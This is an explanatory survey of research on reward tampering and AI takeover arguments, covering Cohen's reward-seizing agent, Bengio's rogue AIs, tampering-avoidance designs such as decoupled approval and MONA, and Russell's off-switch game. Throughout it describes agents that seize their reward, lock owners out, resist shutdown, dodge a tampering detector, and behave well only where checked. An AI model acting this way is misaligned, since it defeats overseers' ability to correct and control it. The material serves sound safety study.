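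Cohen later noticed that his argument needs the test to be possible, and that he had only assumed the agent would lose little by running it. An agent that no longer sees its reward, and knows that it doesn't, cannot run the test, because the two hypotheses no longer make different predictions about anything it can observe. He excused the omission on a technicality, since the loss from running a test that doesn't exist can be treated as infinite, but admitted that two separate assumptions would have been clearer.

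### From a safe signal to a contest with people

After the test, the agent knows that putting a piece of paper in front of the camera will earn it reward. It could leave the paper there and collect 1.0 per step, but only until someone noticed and turned it off. Cohen told Hear This Idea that any tampering short of taking over would therefore be a poor way to get reward over the long term. His interviewer suggested that an agent clever enough to take over could more easily rewrite its own code, for example by setting the memory cell that stores its reward to its maximum value. Cohen answered that the agent would still expect someone to shut it down the next day. It would also have to stop people from changing the cell back.

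A long horizon alone doesn't make a takeover worthwhile. Suppose the agent in the example can attempt one, with success bringing 1.0 per step from then on and failure getting it switched off. If it keeps working, it earns 0.6 per step, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. An agent that already earns 0.95 per step would need a chance above 95 percent. A longer horizon makes the time spent on preparation matter less, but it doesn't lower this threshold. The argument therefore depends on the two assumptions about power, which imply that a takeover is possible and that the agent is good enough to carry it out. Cohen accepts this and doesn't expect an AI at merely human level to pose an existential risk, except by helping to create more advanced AI. A capable agent could also wait, and behave well until its chances improved.

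Suppose the agent succeeds and nobody can reach the camera. The interviewer asked why it would not be content to seal off its surroundings and leave everyone else alone, and Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" If the agent can raise its probability of keeping the maximum reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it will. Over a million steps, that improvement adds an expected gain of only 0.9 of a single step's reward, but an agent that maximizes expected reward takes any gain that doesn't require giving up something it values, and it values energy only as a means to reward. The University of Oxford quotes Cohen as saying that the agent can always use more energy "to make an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors", but people need some of that energy to grow food.

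A commenter on Cohen's essay accepted that advanced agents may intervene in their rewards but didn't see how much else would follow from the six assumptions alone. The objection has some force. None of the six mentions the length of the agent's horizon, although Cohen restricts his conclusion to agents that plan over the long term, and none states that more energy always makes the agent more secure. Cohen does argue this on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, where he says that the probability of an interruption never reaches zero and that using more energy can always reduce it. That is plausible as a claim about physics, but extinction also requires that the agent still gains by using the last of the energy people live on after it has used everything else, and that it has no easier way of making people harmless. I think these are reasonable assumptions about an agent that cares only about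 its signal, but the conclusion is weaker without them.

Cohen thinks that other AI systems would fail to keep such an agent in check if they were also reward maximizers. An agent capable of taking over could offer them the maximum reward forever in exchange for doing nothing, and they would have no reason to refuse. His interviewer proposed giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen considered this unstable, because an agent that convinced people its rival was out to get them would gain a large advantage. This is a serious problem for plans in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, but it depends on the supervisors being reward maximizers in the full sense. Cohen makes an exception for systems that imitate people, since layers of imitated humans supervising each other would behave much like a human organization.

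Cohen estimated how likely these assumptions are to fail in an essay for a prize competition, relying on his own judgment rather than data and deliberately erring on the side of optimism. He gave a 25 percent chance that the assumption about bias would fail in at least 35 percent of the very advanced agents that incautious developers run, and a 30 percent chance that the assumption that an agent loses little by testing would fail in at least 30 percent of them. But he gave only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously capable agent would break at least one of the six assumptions, which matters more because a single agent that satisfies all six could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Counting every route to safety, he put the chance of survival at 61 percent at most, of which 48 points came from people preventing anyone from deploying such agents.

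### Long-term planners and the trouble with testing

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen and colleagues, argues that if developers give an advanced AI the objective of maximizing its reward and at some point withhold the reward, the AI has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop when it gets the opportunity. In the numerical example, an agent that earns 0.6 per step needs a better than 60 percent chance of success before it gambles on a takeover, but if its overseers cut its reward to 0.1, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough.

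The article's wider claim, about long-term planning agents, does not rely on the camera or the test, because these agents' goal need not be reward. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement-learning agents with long horizons are the main example in current research. Cohen says the definition alone does not imply danger, because some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but he says nobody knows how to make one of those.

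Engineers would normally run tests to find out whether an agent would escape human control. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would not work with a sufficiently capable agent, because it might succeed if testers gave it a real chance to escape, and if it recognized that the chance was simulated, it would have every reason to behave well until it was released. Cohen warned that researchers could spend years publishing successful tests of this kind on the best systems of the day, and that all of this work would become irrelevant once an agent could tell it was being tested.

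Some evidence supports the premise that AI systems can recognize tests. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from Bengio's non-profit organization LawZero, cites research from 2025 on models that detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, its test results are a less reliable guide to what it does the rest of the time, though this doesn't show that it plans to escape. Tests can still expose dangerous behavior in systems that don't recognize that they are being tested.

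Looking inside the agent might work better than watching its behavior. Cohen imagines developers who never give a reward above 0.9 and have a tool that shows them what reward the agent expects. If the agent expects to receive 1.0 forever, it has found a way to control the signal, and the developers can destroy it before it acts. Cohen thinks the tool is useful as an alarm, but if the design is unsafe, the developers will have only "the ashes of a supercomputer" even if the tool works perfectly. If they instead train the agent to avoid setting off the alarm, it will take control of the signal and give itself the highest reward that doesn't set off the alarm.

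In the Science article, Cohen and his coauthors propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them, because they don't trust tests. Cohen would relax the rules once researchers could show that a particular design was safe. Regulators would need a proxy for capability, since they could not directly measure whether a system could escape, and he concedes that any such rule would also catch harmless systems. The case for a ban requires only that some long-term planning agents, not necessarily most, would be dangerous and that nobody could tell which.

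### Bengio's rogue AIs

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), Bengio raised a similar worry without relying on the camera, the test or the six assumptions. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He hypothesizes that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because the brain is a biological machine, and that a computer that could learn as well as a human would generally surpass us because it can copy itself, pool what its copies learn, and read very quickly. He concludes that people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals, and that it would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity.

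In answering objections, Bengio says that these are claims about what could happen. They also leave open how an AI would acquire a harmful goal. For him, the simplest route is that a person deliberately builds an AI to kill people. Another is that a person gives an AI instructions that aren't clear enough. For example, someone might ask an AI to fix climate change, and it might design a virus to reduce the human population. A third possibility is reward tampering. An AI might realize that it can maximize its reward by cheating, and its dominant goal may then be to do anything to keep the reward coming. Any other goals, including rules against harming humans, could become insignificant by comparison.

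Bengio illustrates this with addiction. In the experiments that gave wireheading its name, an animal could press a lever that sent a pleasurable current into its brain, and it pressed the lever until it died from not eating or drinking. The analogy explains how an agent might come to care about a signal more than about what the signal stood for, but it does not show why the agent would endanger others, since the animal harmed only itself. Cohen's agent is dangerous because tampering with its reward does not impair it, so it can still plan well enough to make sure that nobody takes away its control of the reward.

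His other analogy, the corporation, fits this better. Society wants corporations to provide useful goods and services, but the goal it can measure and give them is profit within the law. A corporation may find loopholes, or pay a fine for pollution because the fine costs less than cleaning up. It may also lobby for laws that let it make more profit without doing any more good. Bengio treats this as a form of wireheading, since the corporation is changing the rules that determine its own score. Unlike the animal, it remains competent while it does this. The people in a corporation can still refuse an order or report a crime, but Bengio asks readers to imagine one that is smarter than any existing company and doesn't need people to carry out its plans.

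## Which reward-maximizing designs would tamper with their reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent has to learn its goal from its reward signal. Engineers could instead build an agent that plans with a written reward function, and some such agents would have no reason to tamper with that function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) compared several designs by drawing a causal diagram of each and tracing the ways an action could raise the agent's score.

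### Drawing an agent's incentives

Their drawings are causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the quantity the agent maximizes, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Suppose a household robot earns one point for every hour the kitchen is clean. In a diagram of this setup, a square represents what the robot does this hour. An arrow runs from the square to a circle for the state of the kitchen, and another runs from that circle to a diamond for the reward. The reward function, the program that computes the points, has its own circle with an arrow to the reward. If the robot can reach the computer that stores this program, an arrow also runs from its decision to the reward function. The robot can then get points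 by changing the program, but its owner wants it to get them only by keeping the kitchen clean.

An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if the agent's decisions can affect that thing and that thing can affect the agent's reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants her students to do well on a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so she may have an incentive to influence attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but she has no incentive to influence it because her decision can't affect it.

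The rule can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow only means that one thing may depend on another. For example, if the robot's program already gave the maximum score in every situation, the robot would gain nothing by rewriting it. Proving that an agent will tamper requires assumptions about the size of the rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that an agent can rewire its reward to a fixed level above anything it could earn legitimately, and proves that an agent maximizing expected return will do so. It also proves that such an agent resists being switched off whenever its expected return from continuing to run is greater than the zero it would earn once switched off.

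### Changing the function or fooling it

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. A robot tampers with the function if it edits its reward program to award 100 points an hour whatever happens. In some versions of a Super Mario game, a bug lets players run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Function tampering also includes interfering with the feedback that trains or updates the function, for example by avoiding a person who is about to correct it.

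Input tampering leaves the program unchanged but gives it false information. The robot might tape a photograph of a clean kitchen over its camera. In an example from the paper, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, so the car stops driving.

By contrast, suppose the program checks only the floor, and the robot mops the floor but leaves dirty dishes in the sink. The robot is exploiting a badly written reward function without interfering with it, which is specification gaming. The boundary between tampering and specification gaming depends on what the designers intended. Turning the camera toward the wall or toward the next room changes the program's input in both cases, but the designers presumably meant to allow only the second.

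### Which function judges the future?

Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that time. An agent that makes a decision at time $k$ can add up future rewards in either of two ways:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

A standard reinforcement-learning agent uses the sum on the left, which scores each future state with the reward function in force at that time. The sum on the right scores every future state with the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call using this second sum current-RF (reward function) optimization. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

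An agent that uses its current reward function must also predict how it will behave if that function changes. One design, which I will call the guarding agent, expects its later self to follow the new function. Another, the indifferent agent, plans as if its later self would keep following the current one.

Suppose the robot has ten hours left and can keep the kitchen clean throughout. It could instead spend the first hour rewriting its program while the kitchen stays dirty, then collect 100 points in each of the other nine. In a second case, the owner plans to install a new function after the first hour that gives a point for each hour the garden is tidy. The robot would be able to keep the garden tidy only half the time. It could instead spend the first hour locking the owner out, then clean the kitchen for nine hours. The table shows the total each design predicts for each choice.

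| Design | Clean all day | Rewrite the program | Accept the owner's new function | Lock the owner out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 900 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Guarding | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Indifferent | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The standard agent judges its plans by the points it will actually receive, so it rewrites the program. It also locks the owner out, because it would earn fewer points in the garden than in the kitchen. It would welcome a new reward function that was easier to satisfy.

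The guarding agent doesn't rewrite its reward program, because it expects that it would then stop cleaning, and its current reward function gives no reward for a dirty kitchen. But it also locks the owner out of the program for the same reason. If the owner changed the program to reward gardening, the robot would work in the garden and leave the kitchen dirty.

The indifferent agent plans as if it will keep cleaning no matter what happens to the program, so it expects that rewriting the program or locking the owner out would only waste an hour. Once the new reward function is in place, the agent plans by that function and goes out to the garden.

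The designs differ in the same way in the paper's example, a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 point for each rock and takes away 1 for each diamond. The function is corrected if the agent walks over the user's square, and the agent can flip either value by stepping on certain other squares. The standard agent does best by making both values positive and collecting everything. The guarding agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The indifferent agent doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

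*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 result by Everitt and co-authors as showing that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges futures by its current utility function. This is reassuring if that function is right, but if it is wrong, the guarding agent will still protect it. Omohundro's argument that AI systems will protect their goals therefore applies to the guarding agent but not to the indifferent one, which doesn't consider how a change to its goal would affect its later behavior. The indifferent agent's weakness is that it doesn't protect its function from accidents.

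These conclusions depend on assumptions about the function. For the indifferent agent, the function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them it will cooperate. The function must also reward states of the world, not its own contents. The result for the guarding agent also requires that the function carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

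The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an experiment on a grid where the agent could push a word that determined which object earned reward. The task was to collect diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks. An agent that optimized the current reward function left the word alone. It received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

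The agent in this experiment needed "query access" to the reward function, meaning it could ask how the function would score an imagined future. This is easy to provide on a grid, but harder when the reward is a person's opinion of the result, because nobody has written that opinion down as a program. Developers could let the agent query a model of the person's ratings, but the agent would then pursue the model's mistakes as well.

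### Learning the function from people

An agent that learns its reward function from people while acting on it may be able to influence what they teach it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child would earn a reward of 10 for pursuing the banker's goal but only 1 for the doctor's. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. If the parents would give the same answer, the child can learn the goal by asking but can't influence it this way.

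Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function it learns depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. A weaker condition, which they call unriggable, is that the agent's actions can't change the expected reward function. Their chess example shows why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides which color the agent will play, and the agent earns reward if that color wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other color wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded color, so the process is still unriggable, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning.

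Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that use uninfluenceable learning. One treats the reward function people intend as a hidden fact and learns about it from what they say and do. The other works out what reward function people would have settled on if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and optimizes that. In both designs, people's feedback affects the reward only through the agent's later choices, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That incentive could still be dangerous, for example if it led the agent to forcibly interrogate people about their preferences.

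The first design also needs its designers to specify how people's behavior relates to what they want. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the reward people intended. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The second design avoids this problem but may ignore a correction that people would not have made if the agent had followed the harmless policy.

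### Rewarding what the agent believes

A robot that protects its program from changes may still cover its camera. One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to apply the reward function to the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead of the latest camera image. The robot would then gain no reward by taping a photograph of a clean kitchen over the lens, because its estimate would take the photograph into account and still represent the kitchen as dirty.

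This works only if the program reads the estimate correctly, since otherwise the robot may look for beliefs that the program misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the kitchen is clean. The numbers the model uses to represent its estimates must also keep their meaning, because one version of the model might represent 90 percent confidence that the kitchen is clean with the same numbers that another version uses for 10 percent. An indifferent agent has no incentive to change the model, but reading the estimate correctly is hard if it is the internal state of a neural network.

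Another remedy is to compute the reward from the full history of what the agent has seen and done. If some fixed way of behaving reliably does the job, a reward function exists that rewards only that behavior, so taping up a photograph would earn nothing. But an engineer who could write this function could usually program the robot to behave that way directly.

### Feedback that actions cannot influence

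In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have a supervisor give an approval score at each step for how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. The agent tries to maximize approval for its next action and ignores the approval it will receive later. It draws two actions independently from its policy, and takes one while asking for feedback on the other.

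Suppose the supervisor gives 5 for working and 0 for pressing a button that adds 100 to whatever score the agent receives on that step. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, it receives 5 for working and 100 for pressing, so it learns to press. Suppose instead that it asks for feedback on a separately chosen action. On steps when it presses the button, it receives 105 if it asks about working and 100 if it asks about pressing. On steps when it doesn't press the button, it receives 5 and 0. Working scores 5 points more in either case, so the agent learns to work.

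In general, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the approval for action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. The training algorithm multiplies the score by $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, the direction of change that makes $k$ more likely. Because the agent chooses $k$ independently of the action that caused the tampering, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

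The last factor is always zero, because making some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update.

The experiments took place in a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built for studying tampering (*REALab*, 2020). The agent's job is to collect apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw was ever off by more than a fixed threshold.

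| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with feedback that no block can corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

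The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and avoided detection in 46 percent of episodes. Most of the reduction in tampering came from having agents pursue approval short-sightedly. Agents that received approval for the action they took tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. Asking for approval of a separate action instead removed most of the remaining tampering.

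The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations, because some actions might raise the score only when the agent asks about those same actions. The assumption doesn't hold exactly in their simulated world, yet the method worked there. The proof also assumes that approval is accurate. In the experiment, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is far better supervision than a person could give an agent with abilities beyond their own.

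Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, pursued the short-sighted half of this idea. Their method optimizes each action only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward but not any later ones. In a grid environment, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, but an agent trained with MONA did not. The overseer must not base approval on how the action turned out, because this would give the agent a reason to tamper with the evidence of its results.

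The agent can still try to mislead the overseer about its current action. It also won't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first mistook for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think this drawback is too serious for today's systems and recommend only developing the method for more capable ones.

### Reinforcement learning is not one objective

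Even without these remedies, reinforcement-learning algorithms don't all maximize reward in the same sense. Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when the action that takes place differs from the one the agent chose, for example because a supervisor overrides it. They compared four algorithms:

- Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action afterward.
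- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the next action will be one drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually takes place, including any override.
- Evolution strategies try out variations of the whole policy and favor those that earn the most reward.

These algorithms have the same goal when nobody interferes. Langlois and Everitt prove that when someone does interfere, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best without interference, provided they try every action often enough.

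In one experiment, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, doing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 and cheating earned 1. In reality, honesty earned 2 and cheating earned 3. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first checked whether its policy would cheat in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3.

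| Algorithm | Task it chose | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Cheats |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Cheats |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Cheats |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Cheats |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept choosing the real task and getting caught. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the supervisor by staying in the simulation. Evolution strategies learned to behave well where the supervisor was checking and cheat where it wasn't, and earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt say the agents that got caught are arguably preferable, because their failure shows the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

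Another test gave the agent a chance to disable its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. But in a world where a bottle of whisky made the agent's later actions erratic, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it and the other two did not. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions also ignores the damage it does to itself, unless the designers model that damage as part of the environment. These environments are very small, but they show that training an agent by reinforcement learning does not by itself give it a reason to resist its overseers.

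### From the written objective to the trained system

Given these results, the claim that a reward maximizer will take control of its reward applies only to agents that maximize the reward they will actually receive over a long future. Engineers would also describe agents with other objectives as maximizing reward, but those agents may protect their current reward function, ignore changes to it, or have no reason to look beyond their next action.

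Choosing a safer objective helps only if the trained system really optimizes it. Everitt and colleagues analyze only the objective that developers set, not any goals that a learned system acquires. Their diagrams describe an agent that already maximizes the quantity in the diamond. The objective itself can also be hard to identify from the feedback. Uesato and colleagues found that their version of Q-learning could converge on tampering if they left out one correction to the size of its updates, even though the feedback was the same.

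They also leave open whether an agent that never had a chance to tamper in training would tamper when it got one. MONA has a similar limitation. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step tampering, but it can't remove a motive the model acquired in some other way.

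## Is the problem reward, or any fixed objective?

The household-robot designs all maximize some reward function, but differ in which function they use and when. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the 2024 *Science* article on long-term planning agents, thinks the danger starts earlier, when developers build a machine that treats any objective, reward included, as complete and certain.

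### The standard model

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the approach in which people supply an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it the "standard model". A route planner looks for the shortest route, and a reinforcement-learning system looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Control theorists, statisticians and economists also work this way. Russell traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not ends, to von Neumann and Morgenstern. AI researchers adopted it when they defined a machine's intelligence by how well its choices can be expected to achieve its objectives.

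Russell calls the standard model a mistake, despite its achievements. The definition of intelligence suits people, who have their own objectives, but a machine gets its objectives from someone else, who may have left something out. He accepts that a fixed objective may be appropriate in an artificial game such as chess, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone could specify human objectives completely and correctly for a machine acting in the real world. An extract from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), published in IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, describes social-media algorithms that learned to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences.

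A bad objective would matter less if people could always replace it. Russell argues that a capable machine may act in advance to make sure it achieves its current objective, and that people may lose control of it as a result. The objective doesn't have to include survival, because, as he wrote in 2016, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine also doesn't need consciousness or any goal of its own, and Russell (2023) repeated in testimony to the US Senate that the objectives machines pursue come from us.

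Unlike Cohen's argument, Russell's requires people to get the objective wrong. Cohen's magic box measures exactly what people want, and his agent still covers the camera. But Russell's argument applies to more kinds of machine, including those with no reward signal to seize, whose objective is instead written into their program, as with the robot that locked its owner out to protect its reward function.

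Russell's remedy is to build machines that pursue people's objectives but start out uncertain what those objectives are. The machines learn about them from what people do, including their choices, commands and requests. If people could state their objectives completely and correctly, Russell says, the standard model would be a special case of this one.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about an objective doesn't make a machine cautious by itself. A machine that can't learn anything more can average the possible objectives and act as if it were certain of the result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) showed that uncertainty can make a machine cautious when a person with an off switch can provide more information.

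In the game, a machine is considering a plan that would affect a person. It can carry out the plan without asking her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to her by telling her the plan and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's objective is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain how good the plan is.

Suppose it believes that the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, it expects

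$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

If it defers to a person who always judges rightly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The machine therefore prefers to leave the switch in her hands. If she instead errs a quarter of the time, she stops a quarter of the good plans and allows a quarter of the bad ones:

$$0.6 \times 0.75 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.25 \times (-10) = 4.5 - 1 = 3.5.$$

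Deferring is still better than acting at once. The table shows what happens as the machine becomes more confident.

| Machine's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 2 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 90 percent | 8 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

A machine that is certain of +10 gains nothing from a perfect judge and loses 2.5 by deferring to a fallible one, so it bypasses her. A machine that is 90 percent sure also bypasses her. If $p$ is the machine's probability that the plan is good and $e$ is the person's error rate, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p-e)$. Deferring is better than acting only when

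$$e < 1-p,$$

which means that the person must be less likely to misjudge the plan than the machine thinks it is to be wrong about it. This simple rule depends on the equal stakes. If the bad outcome were −100, a machine that was 90 percent sure would expect −1 from acting and 4.25 from deferring to the fallible person, so it would defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is a perfect judge, deferring to her is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the machine believes about the plan's value. Deferring is strictly better if the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value. They also prove that a machine that is certain of the plan's value has a reason to bypass the person unless she is perfectly rational.

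### What deference depends on

The machine in this game already has the goal of doing what is best for the person, so the result shows how such a machine would behave but not how to train one. A machine whose only goal was a high score would treat the off switch as a threat to that score, however uncertain it was about the person's preferences. Cohen's agent is also uncertain about what its reward stands for, and this leads it to run a test, because the reward it receives shows whether the test succeeded. Russell's machine never receives a final score, only evidence about what people want, and changing that evidence would not change whether it had helped them.

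The person's choice must also depend on whether the plan is good. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth 1 in the first example and acting would be worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. The same reasoning would lead a machine to ignore adults if it wrongly thought they were as unreliable as toddlers.

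A machine's confidence also normally grows as it learns. Someone who errs 5 percent of the time can stop the machine in the example when it is 90 percent sure, but not when it is 99 percent sure. If the machine's confidence is justified, bypassing her may benefit her on average. The danger is a machine that is confident because it never considered the possibility that matters, and so treats a valid correction as her mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that overconfident agents will be hard to correct.

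Developers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A developer who wants to sell a useful product therefore has some reason to make the machine more confident than is safe.

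The game also has only one round, and the person is the machine's only source of information. In the first example, a machine that could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan was good, and then decide would expect 6, compared with 3.5 from deferring to the fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and calls the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers players who don't see everything relevant.

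Russell lists further problems with inferring people's preferences from their behavior. A machine that assumed a chess player was perfectly rational might conclude from his losing move that he wanted to lose. People's preferences also change with experience, so a machine might gradually influence them until they were easier to satisfy. This is a weakness in the remedy, because a machine built to satisfy people's preferences has a reason to change them unless its designers specify which preferences count.

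### Can reward express every goal?

Russell treats reinforcement learning as one version of the standard model. If the reward hypothesis is right, a reward can express any goal, so reinforcement learning covers the other versions too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it.

They represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, some utility function $u$ represents them. One can then define the reward for each event as the utility it adds:

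$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $t$ is the next event, and $h \cdot t$ is the history with that event added. The rewards for a whole history add up to its utility, so the four axioms alone are enough to write a goal as a sum of rewards. But each reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent might need a complete memory of its past to compute it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

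Markov rewards require a fifth axiom. Suppose someone prefers an afternoon at the beach to one at a museum. If the same train journey comes before either, she may care less about the difference, but her preference must not reverse, and it must shrink by a factor that depends only on the journey. Bowling and colleagues call this temporal γ-indifference. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

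$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with event $t$ and continues with $h$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1.

The fifth axiom explains why a Markov reward can't express the task from Abel and colleagues in which the designer accepts any policy that takes a different action in each of two states. Her preference between actions in the second state reverses depending on which action the agent took in the first. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state, in this case a record of the earlier action, can avoid the problem.

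Some goals violate the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximize one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. For example, a delivery van might have to deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of charge a day on average. Staying in the depot delivers nothing and uses 5 units.

| Plan | Average parcels | Average charge | Within the limit? |
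|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Fast route | 20 | 15 | No |
| Coin toss between the slow route and the depot | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between the fast route and the depot | 10 | 10 | Yes |

The owner prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the van leaves the depot, she prefers the fast route. This violates independence, because mixing both routes with the same third option, staying in the depot, changes which one she prefers. So no utility function or reward represents her goal.

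Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. So a designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may be unable to write the right reward even if she knows exactly what she wants. They also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, and fewer tasks had one when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. But they also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward in a known environment or establishing that none exists.

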